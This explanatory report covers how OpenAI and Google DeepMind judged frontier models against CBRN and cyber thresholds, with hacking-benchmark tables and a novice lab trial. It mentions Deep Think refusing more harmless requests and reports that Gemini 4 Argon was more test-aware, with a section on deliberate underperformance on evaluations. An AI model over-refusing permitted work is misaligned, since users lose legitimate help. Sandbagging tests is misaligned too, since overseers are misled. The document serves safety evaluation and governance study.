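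OpenAI protected GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differently from its general models. The model refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that ordinary models may decline. OpenAI relied mainly on restricting access to approved organisations with a legitimate scientific purpose and good security, and on reviewing afterwards how they had used the model. It did not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the plan. In September 2026 OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide.

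The model that OpenAI most clearly placed at High had fewer automatic barriers than the models it had placed there as a precaution. The framework allows this, but with fewer barriers, vetting customers becomes far more important.

### The same practice in cybersecurity

OpenAI has also classified models as a precaution in cybersecurity. It described GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, as very capable but below High. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. A month later it applied High safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Less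 than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

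## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think: the early warning

Before testing Deep Think, Google DeepMind had judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family released on 25 March 2025, to be below the CCL for CBRN risk. In August it found many of the same weaknesses in Deep Think but would not say that Deep Think was below the CCL.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as below the CCL

In June 2025, Google's Gemini Team (2025) concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that 2.5 Pro had not reached a CCL in any of the FSF's four areas: CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and "deceptive alignment", which concerns a model's ability to get around human oversight.

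The team thought 2.5 Pro might lower the barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages of some CBRN attacks. The model gave "incremental uplift" over what a person could find by searching, because it brought together scattered procedures and filled gaps in them. But it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages, the difficult steps an attack depends on. The team gave this as its reason for placing the model below CBRN Uplift Level 1.

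It added that people could already get many of the same concepts from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. This is weaker support than it seems, because the CCL's baseline is a person without generative AI, so help that Gemini 2.0 already gave still counts. The overlap shows that 2.5 Pro was a modest step up from 2.0, which is reassuring only if 2.0 was well below the CCL.

Outside testers also found Gemini 2.5 Pro's help useful but incomplete. One group had specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers with a set mission and limited time and resources. They questioned the model to build a plan, which was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate information about experiments and solving problems, but its steps were too general to enable an attacker. Another group examined radiological and nuclear risks, without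 measuring uplift, and found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on.

Both groups worked with an early version of the model, from May. They could switch off its safety filters, but this would not undo any refusals it had learned in training, so they may not have seen everything the model could do.

Google had set its alert threshold for CBRN "significantly below" the CCL, and 2.5 Pro did not reach that either. In a model card it updated on 9 May, Google wrote that it could therefore "assume" that models developed before the next regular tests would not reach the CCL. By June the Gemini Team had softened this, writing that such models were "unlikely" to reach it. The team made the same forecast for every other CCL except one in cybersecurity, for which 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold.

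### The cyber alert

A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their overall cost, or the resources they need, to a tenth or less. Google tested for this with 48 hacking challenges from an outside vendor. They cover four skills: researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

| Difficulty | March version | May version | Versions up to early June |
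|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8 challenges) | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Medium (28) | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Hard (12) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| All (48) | 21 | 22 | 27 |

The March version had already reached the alert threshold. The Gemini Team thought that revisions over the next few months could produce a model that reached the CCL, so Google began testing cyber capabilities more often and sped up its work on mitigations. It repeated some of the tests on the May version and reported that no model reached the CCL in the additional tests.

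The team's reason was that 2.5 Pro still struggled with many of the hard challenges, the ones most like real attacks. Yet by June it had solved half of them, a result the team called "surprisingly high aptitude".

Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 30 to 50 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge about 79% of the time in 30 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. A solved challenge therefore doesn't show that the model can do the task reliably, though a real attacker may also be able to try many times.

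In this case, Google could say that 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It did not publish the score that triggered the alert, but readers can see how many of the hardest challenges the model failed. Google had no comparable scale for CBRN, where its conclusions depended much more on expert judgement.

Google published none of these results when it released 2.5 Pro. The first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It contained no results on dangerous capabilities, only a promise of a report "coming soon". According to TIME, Google added details of specific evaluations on 28 April, more than a month after the public began using the model.

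### Why Google ran the full tests on Deep Think

Deep Think was available to fewer people. Google offered it to AI Ultra subscribers, who could make a set number of requests a day, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

Google DeepMind ran its full set of FSF tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" between it and the versions of 2.5 Pro tested earlier. The company did not specify the differences, but Deep Think scored much higher on general benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 60.7%, compared with 31.6% for 2.5 Pro.

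Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so Deep Think's advantage probably came from its additional training and from working through several ideas in parallel, rather than from newer information. This matters for weapons risk because a model may become more useful to an attacker by making better use of information it already has.

Google DeepMind tested a preliminary version of Deep Think whose prompt and technical set-up differed slightly from those of the released version. It did not think these differences meaningfully affected its assessment.

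### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The laboratory began with multiple-choice questions from three outside sources, all of which it had also used on 2.5 Pro. The sources were an earlier version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test; three parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions that includes ProtocolQA; and the biology and chemistry sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The laboratory shuffled the answers over 100 runs so that their order would not affect the results, and reported the average.

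Google DeepMind said these questions cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, as Ho and Berg had argued about biology tests in general.

Deep Think scored higher than the best previous Gemini model on every benchmark. The scores made it harder to argue that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, but by Google DeepMind's reasoning they could not show that it had reached the CCL. The Gemini Team had described 2.5 Pro's gains on the same benchmarks as "statistically higher", but Google DeepMind made no such claim for Deep Think, so some of its gains may have been small.

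The open-ended questions tested more of what an attacker would have to work out. Each covered a short step in a longer attack, and experts graded the answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and how easily someone could act on them. The questions ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones that would challenge anyone without a PhD and many years of experience. They also varied in the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm.

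These questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind ran no internal open-ended assessment of chemical threats and left them to its outside testers, so its CBRN finding had less internal evidence for chemical threats.

When the experts gave Deep Think the same prompts as earlier models, its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. In some fields, they were also more precise, more realistic and potentially actionable. But Deep Think did not consistently or completely enable progress through all the key bottleneck steps.

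In June, the Gemini Team had used almost the same words to explain why 2.5 Pro was below the CCL. In August, Google DeepMind no longer considered this shortcoming enough to settle the question. The main new evidence came from a group of experts who tested whole attack scenarios.

### The fifteen experts

Google DeepMind brought together eight internal and seven external experts for what it called focused red-teaming. It chose scenarios where its regular tests and the model's performance had raised early concerns. The experts then examined everything an actor with few resources would need to do to carry out an attack.

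Afterwards, it surveyed the experts on how much Deep Think would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but they estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of the process compared with web searches, which are a suitable baseline for the CCL.

The difficulty is inferring uplift for a whole attack from uplift in some of its parts. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each of the two easier steps and a 10% chance of completing each of the two harder ones. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.25%.

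If a model raises the chance of success on each of the easier steps to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.81%, more than three times the original, but the attack would still fail more than 99% of the time. If the model instead raises the chance on just one of the harder steps from 10% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1.25%, five times the original. Help with a bottleneck can therefore matter more than help with several easier steps, which is why Google DeepMind concentrated on bottlenecks.

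The example also shows why two experts could agree about what Deep Think can do but disagree about whether it reaches the CCL. An attacker's chances rise threefold or fivefold in relative terms, but by about half a percentage point or one percentage point in absolute terms. The CCL requires a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause a mass casualty event, but its definition does not specify which kind of increase counts. The experts' disagreement about the baseline makes the problem worse, because doubling a 10% chance adds ten times as much risk as doubling a 1% chance.

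Like OpenAI's seven experts, these fifteen estimated uplift that nobody had measured, so their estimates could have been too high or too low. Google DeepMind also did not report whether its own experts, who made up more than half of the group, gave higher or lower estimates than the outside ones.

Despite these limits, Google DeepMind gave the red-teaming exercise more weight than the question tests. It said the exercise, combined with the model's "general capabilities", was the main reason it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. It did not define general capabilities or explain how it combined them with the experts' judgement.

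### What the outside testers had found by the launch

Google DeepMind also gave Deep Think to independent groups to test with methods they chose themselves. These groups had found that earlier Gemini models could summarise information and suggest broad strategies, but often could not turn them into complete, error-free instructions for an actor with few resources.

Google DeepMind had only interim results for Deep Think when it launched. The model was good at breaking down complex questions, had improved at planning, and sometimes gave specific technical help that someone could act on. But its answers varied, and some contained errors or inconsistencies that only an expert would notice.

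These errors are an obstacle for an attacker without such knowledge, who might follow bad advice and not know why an experiment failed. They would matter less to a trained biologist with little money, who could also count as low-resourced under Google DeepMind's definition.

Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think was somewhat more capable than earlier models but shared some of their limitations, and said it would continue testing. It released the model before its outside testers had finished. The extra safeguards it had already put in place make that decision easier to defend, but any worrying final result would have come after subscribers had access.

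### The alert and the unanswered question about the CCL

Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, but it had not determined whether the model had reached the CCL itself. It wrote "More evaluation needed" in the summary of results, and in its account of the safeguards it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL.

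Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but Google DeepMind stated that the model had not reached that CCL. It solved 27 of the 48 hacking challenges, some of which had become harder since June, and still struggled with the hard ones. For CBRN, Google DeepMind was unsure whether the model had already reached the CCL that the alert was supposed to warn of in advance.

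Google DeepMind was sure that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN but unsure whether it had reached the CCL. The Decoder blurred this distinction when it reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold.

There was good evidence that Deep Think was below the CCL. Its answers were inconsistent, it did not get users through every bottleneck, and its mistakes could be hard for a non-expert to spot. Google DeepMind also pointed out that making such a weapon is difficult and prone to failure, and that an attacker would need specialised skills and access to restricted tools and materials.

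These practical obstacles limit how much any chatbot can help, but they are much the same for Deep Think and 2.5 Pro, so they cannot explain why Google DeepMind was confident about one model and unsure about the other. Deep Think's own limitations are more relevant, but most of them had also appeared in 2.5 Pro.

One explanation for the change is that Deep Think was more dangerous, which its higher scores and more detailed answers support. Another is that Google DeepMind had become better at detecting danger. It said that work with internal and external experts had improved its ability to identify areas of significant uplift, and it described the in-depth red-teaming as an addition to its usual tests. It did not report doing the same red-teaming on 2.5 Pro. If the fifteen experts had tested both models and found substantial uplift in each, the June conclusion about 2.5 Pro would look overconfident.

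The finding also suggests that the gap between the alert threshold and the CBRN CCL was too small, or the earlier tests too insensitive, for Google to rely on the regular testing schedule alone. In June, the Gemini Team had considered it unlikely that any model developed before the next regular tests would reach the CCL, but by 1 August Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had. The forecast may still have been right, since Deep Think may well have been below the CCL. Google caught the problem before release because the FSF requires extra tests after an exceptional jump.

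### The safeguards Google DeepMind added

Google DeepMind began with threat models from internal specialists and outside partners, who identified the bottleneck steps in each attack. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT agent, it expected an attacker to need many interactions with the model, which would give the safeguards more chances to detect the attempt.

Some safeguards act on the model itself and others on the system around it. Both aim to prevent answers that would materially help with a CBRN attack, while affecting harmless answers as little as possible. Google DeepMind said it could update them quickly after discovering a new kind of misuse. It also counted its usage limits as protection, because they slow an attacker who is collecting information or looking for a way around the defences.

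It then reviews what people have done with the model in two tiers:

- An automated process looks through usage and flags possible misuse.
- People, including CBRN specialists, review the flagged prompts and answers.

This monitoring runs offline, so Google DeepMind can use slower but more powerful methods. However, the monitoring cannot stop the answers it reviews. It can reveal misuse that the live safeguards missed and help improve them, but someone who needed only one or two dangerous answers might already have them. It is better suited to catching the long series of requests that Google DeepMind expected from an attacker.

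If a reviewer confirms a case of egregious misuse, Google DeepMind may limit or disable the account. It also had red teams test whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, including universal ones, and used their findings to improve the safeguards.

Deep Think required no new security for its weights because Google DeepMind said its measures already matched RAND's security level 2, which the FSF recommends for CBRN Uplift Level 1. The decision to act before confirming that the model had reached this CCL would have been harder if the CCL had called for protection that the laboratory did not yet have.

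Google DeepMind also wrote an internal safety case, in which it argued that the mitigations addressed the risks it had identified. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before the launch. Safety cases are a major part of the FSF's process for models that have reached a CCL, but Google DeepMind prepared this one without deciding that Deep Think had reached one.

Users may have noticed that Deep Think refused more requests than 2.5 Pro. In automated tests of ordinary content safety, it broke Google's rules for text answers less often, but its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9 percentage points lower. Google DeepMind attributed the lower score to refusals of harmless requests. It did not say whether the CBRN safeguards contributed, or measure how often they blocked legitimate scientific questions.

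### What Google DeepMind kept private

The card describes the kinds of evidence Google DeepMind used fairly fully, but leaves out much of what a reader would need to check its conclusion. It gives no numerical alert threshold for CBRN. There may not have been one, since the finding relied so heavily on expert judgement. For AI research, by contrast, the Gemini Team had described an alert threshold based on a specific average score.

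No single test can measure this risk, so it is reasonable for the alert threshold to depend on judgement. But unless Google DeepMind wrote down in advance what would count as an alert, even its own staff could find it hard to tell whether they applied the same standard to 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. Publishing the criteria would have let outsiders check too.

Google DeepMind also withheld the experts' estimates of how much Deep Think would raise an attacker's chances of success and how much time it would save. This is the most important omission because the estimates were central to the finding. Readers cannot tell whether "substantial uplift" meant that the chances rose by 20% or tenfold, or how widely the experts disagreed.

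Google DeepMind also did not publish the safety case or any figures on how well the safeguards performed. It disclosed that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case, but not what evidence persuaded the council or how much risk remained.

Google DeepMind said it was keeping its threat models secret to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because threat models identify the steps at which an attacker most needs help. It applies less well to the experts' estimates, since a range of answers for each scenario would be of little use to an attacker without a description of the scenario. Some details of the safety case could help people evade the safeguards, but Google DeepMind could probably have published a summary with test results.

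### Criticism of Google's disclosure

Four weeks after the Deep Think card came out, British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises about safety reporting when it released 2.5 Pro. They made the accusation in a letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. The press counted 60 signatories, but the campaign group PauseAI's page for the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), gives the number as 63.

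In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that the parliamentarians called the late model card "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside organisations that test each model and say when the testing took place.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain how outside bodies, including governments, took part in testing. The promise set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still kept it, but a report published weeks after a release does little to help anyone decide whether the release is safe.

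Google had a weaker record on outside testing. In April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had not answered when they asked whether the UK or US government institutes had tested 2.5 Pro. In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

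The first card had drawn criticism in the spring too. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He said the missing results might mean that Google had not finished its safety tests, or that it had decided to hold results back until a model was available to everyone.

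A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google had already said that it completed internal safety tests before the release. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, and the parliamentarians argued that calling the release experimental did not remove the company's obligations.

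In August, Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including some by the UK institute. This does not answer the complaint about timing, because the institute got access after the public did.

Google did better with Deep Think in one respect by publishing the CBRN findings at launch instead of a month later. But it described the outside testers only as "a small set of specialist independent groups" and did not say whether they included a government institute. The AI Agent Index, MIT's catalogue of AI agents, notes a similar omission in Google's description of red-teaming for the Gemini app. Because Google did not name the testers, outsiders could not ask them how the interim CBRN results turned out and had to wait for Google DeepMind to report them.

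## What Google DeepMind did after Deep Think

In November 2025, Google DeepMind answered the open question of whether Deep Think had reached the CCL for CBRN, in one sentence of its safety report on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote that it had at first been unable to rule this out, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe or date the analysis, or say who had done it.

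Google DeepMind does not seem to have published the further study of Deep Think. In November 2026, the company's index of model cards, *Model cards*, still dated the Deep Think card to 1 August 2025, so the company had apparently never replaced the words "More evaluation needed". In July 2026, the only full safety report listed on its frontier safety page was for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither page listed a separate study of Deep Think.

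"Confirmed" is a strong word here, because Google DeepMind had no finding to confirm in August. Its outside testers were still testing Deep Think when it launched, and their final results may have settled the question. Google DeepMind may also have done more red-teaming or re-examined its existing evidence.

It is also unclear which threshold Deep Think did not reach. On 22 September 2025, after the launch, Google issued version 3.0 of the FSF, which redefined CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind did not say which definition it had applied to Deep Think. Its next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, began "Under the updated FSF", which suggests that it had judged Deep Think by the old one. In that case, Deep Think fell short of the level that Google had been unsure about in August, whereas a judgement under the new definition would concern a different threshold.

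### How the definition changed

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "a low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What help they get | The model can "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| What results | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
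| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |

Some of these changes make the level easier to reach. Google DeepMind added attackers with moderate resources and dropped the words "significantly" and "substantial". But it also now defines the level by how much harm to expect rather than by what an attacker could do, and that change probably matters more.

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by each attempt's chance of success and the damage a success would do. In the earlier example, a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.25% to 0.81%, which could well count as a substantial increase under the old wording. Under the new wording, whether the increase is substantial also depends on how many people try. If ten groups tried every year and a successful attack harmed 10,000 people, the model would add about 560 expected casualties a year. If one group tried every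 ten years, it would add about six. Testing the model cannot establish which estimate is right, because the model is the same in both cases.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that such estimates are "highly uncertain", because there is little historical or experimental data. It based them on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and said that even rough figures help it decide which scenarios matter most. This approach is reasonable, but the company hasn't published the scenarios or the figures.

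The new phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that the expected increase must itself be severe, in which case six casualties a year would presumably not count. Or it could mean any increase in the expected harm from severe attacks, in which case they would. Google did not define "severe" with a number either. "Mass casualty event" was also vague, but it at least referred to a kind of event.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and mitigation. There is a good case for this, since help with a laboratory procedure matters only if it makes harm more likely or worse. They added that Google would keep applying safeguards before models reached a CCL.

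### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro reached neither the CCL nor the alert threshold. Google was therefore less concerned about it than about Deep Think, although the newer model did at least as well on the biology questions whose results Google described. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench and did notably better than Deep Think on the DNA-cloning section. Its score on SecureBio's virology questions did not change significantly.

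The model's answers to open-ended questions were more reassuring. They were mostly accurate, but they contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with low or moderate resources would need. Most of the uplift Google found came from saving time.

Google's experts also red-teamed whole attack scenarios. They divided each scenario into stages, each with a short summary of what a person could find using only the internet, and then tried to get something more useful from the model. They found minimal uplift in all four CBRN fields. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time by compiling public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was on the web.

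The outside testers reached similar conclusions. In chemistry and biology, they thought the model could save time for people with technical training but was of minimal, and sometimes negative, value to people with less training. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. Google also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, although that trial had used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other older models.

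Google ran the full set of tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then did limited extra testing on the final version and found no reason to repeat the whole assessment.

### Why a newer model caused less alarm

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". With this explanation, Google came close to conceding that the model might have reached the threshold under the old definition. Google could have settled the question by judging Gemini 3 Pro against both definitions, but it reported only the result under the new one.

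Google also redefined its cyber threshold in terms of expected harm, but Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold there. It solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google placed it below the cyber CCL because it could not complete any of 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack. Google published nothing that would let a reader measure the model's distance from the CBRN CCL in this way.

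Better testing may explain part of the change. The fifteen experts who tested Deep Think estimated its uplift over web searches in a survey, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro red-teamers had a summary of the internet-only answer for each stage. Someone who hasn't checked what is on the web can easily give a model too much credit. If that happened in August, the experts overestimated when they reported "substantial uplift" from Deep Think, and the later finding is more accurate. However, Google said in August that better testing had helped it find uplift, and by November it was finding very little in its tests. The experts' estimates are unpublished, so readers cannot tell which exercise was more accurate.

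Some of the difference may reflect judgement, particularly about saved time. Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro's time savings were too small to lead to additional expected harm at severe scale. But a group that prepares in months instead of years can make more attempts, and expected harm depends partly on the number of attempts. Google may have accounted for this in its private estimates.

Gemini 3 Pro may also have been less useful to an attacker than Deep Think because it lacked Deep Think's parallel reasoning. Google's index has no card for Gemini 3 Deep Think, the same mode built on Gemini 3. However, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation of the next model in the series, concentrating on Deep Think mode, and that model was also below the CBRN alert threshold. The lack of parallel reasoning therefore can't fully explain why Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold.

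| Model | Google's description of its CBRN help | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | "uplift in some stages of some harm journeys" | Reached | Undecided; in November, not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | "accurate and occasionally actionable" | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, February 2026 | "highly accurate and actionable" | Not reached | Not reached |

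Google described the help in more worrying terms in February than in November, but its verdict did not change. Google DeepMind said Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the CCL because it did not give novel or sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages of an attack. Google had considered a similar reason enough to place Gemini 2.5 Pro below the CCL, but not Deep Think.

The definition is therefore the most likely reason that the models stopped triggering the alert, since Google cites it and the models were not getting weaker. Google's reason for concluding that Deep Think had not reached the CCL is less clear, because better evidence could have justified that conclusion under either definition.

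In February, Google DeepMind also restored its claim that it "can assume" no model will reach a CCL before the next regular tests if the current model is below the alert threshold. It had softened that claim in June 2025. Deep Think is a reason to be cautious about the assumption, because Google needed an extra round of tests and further analysis to conclude that the model was below the CCL.

### Tracked Capability Levels

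On 17 April 2026, Google issued version 3.1 of the framework, which added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives the same attackers uplift in reference scenarios, creating a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm". Google did not change its definition of the CBRN CCL.

TCLs did not replace alert thresholds. Google DeepMind attaches different duties to each:

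| | What it indicates | What Google must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment | Assess how close the model is and prepare a response plan |
| CBRN TCL | The model could contribute to significant harm | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and have a governance body accept it before external release |
| CBRN CCL | The model could contribute to severe harm | Do the same, and also write a safety case |

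Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the CCL from RAND's level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It recommends no particular security level for the CBRN TCL.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the new level because it requires Google to manage risks before they become severe, and suggested that other companies consider something similar. The newsletter's writers work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but write in a personal capacity. The post also objected that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain how to tell them apart in practice.

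The objection is serious because Google's duties depend on whether it calls a harm severe or significant. Suppose a model greatly increased the likelihood of a chemical attack that could kill a few dozen people. Google would have to write a safety case if it called that harm severe, but not if it called it significant. OpenAI's definition of severe harm can be disputed in other ways, but its minimum of thousands of casualties would exclude this attack.

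The new level may also restore some of what Google removed in September 2025. The old CCL might have covered help with an attack that kills dozens, since such an attack could plausibly count as a mass casualty event. Under version 3.0, the attack might not have been severe enough to qualify, and for nearly seven months there was no lower CBRN threshold to cover it. In April, Flynn and colleagues added a paragraph to their post saying that the purpose of TCLs is to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". In the meantime, Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a precaution.

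### Whether the 2025 precaution became a rule

Google acted without knowing whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. The TCL covers smaller harms, not uncertainty about whether a model has reached a CCL. As frontierrisk also points out, the TCL isn't just a new name for the early warning.

The TCL would probably still apply to a model like Deep Think. A model that might help someone kill thousands can presumably also help with smaller attacks, so Google would have to add safeguards and have the remaining risk reviewed, whatever it decided about the CCL. This is more than what an alert required in 2025, but less than what Google did for Deep Think, because the TCL doesn't require a safety case.

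But Google must first find that the model has reached the TCL, and could be just as unsure about that. Version 3.1 has no rule for this and provides alert thresholds only for CCLs.

Five months earlier, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind had stated a rule much closer to its 2025 practice. It wrote that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. As with Deep Think, Google applies safeguards unless there is enough evidence that the model is safe without them. However, Google did not write the label into version 3.1, so it remains a description of the company's practice in a report on one model.

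Two other changes in version 3.1 could make early warnings rarer. Google DeepMind now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, whereas in 2025 it had placed the CBRN alert "significantly below" the CCL. And if a model triggers an alert while still far from the CCL, Google's response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible because an alert that every new model triggers isn't informative, but the framework does not require Google to tell anyone outside the company when it does this.

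### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Google limited access because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, so the restricted launch does not suggest a new finding about biology.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN separately against the CCL and the TCL, with about five pages on the first and one on the second. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi summarized the overall frontier safety results by writing that Google "cannot rule out various thresholds". This resembles Google's position on Deep Think, but the remark covers several kinds of risk and does not name CBRN, so it does not show that Google was again unsure about CBRN Uplift Level 1.

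The CBRN chapter also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. A poor score on biology questions is reassuring only if the model is not holding back. thezvi found that Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affected its results was mixed.

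## Later evidence on whether models of this generation help novices

Neither company reported measuring what novices could do in a laboratory with ChatGPT agent or Deep Think before deciding how to treat those models. OpenAI had given novices two written quizzes, and Google DeepMind had asked experts for estimates. Seven months after ChatGPT agent came out, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial that measured novices' laboratory performance, though with other models. Earlier laboratory studies had been much smaller or shorter.

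### How the laboratory trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, but they received a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try each task as often as they liked.

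The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease. The other two tasks were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA.

The second group could use Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4 models. GPT-5 became available to the group on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. All the models ran without safety classifiers. This suits a test of the two thresholds, because both concern a model without safeguards.

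The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, helped fund the trial, and staff from both companies helped design it. To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them.

### The result and its uncertainty

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

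| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also completed that task about six days sooner.

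In the first row of the table, only nine people finished, five without models and four with them. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial could therefore easily have missed a substantial benefit.

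The researchers later fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks and accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, the second estimate implies a success rate of about 9% with language models, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

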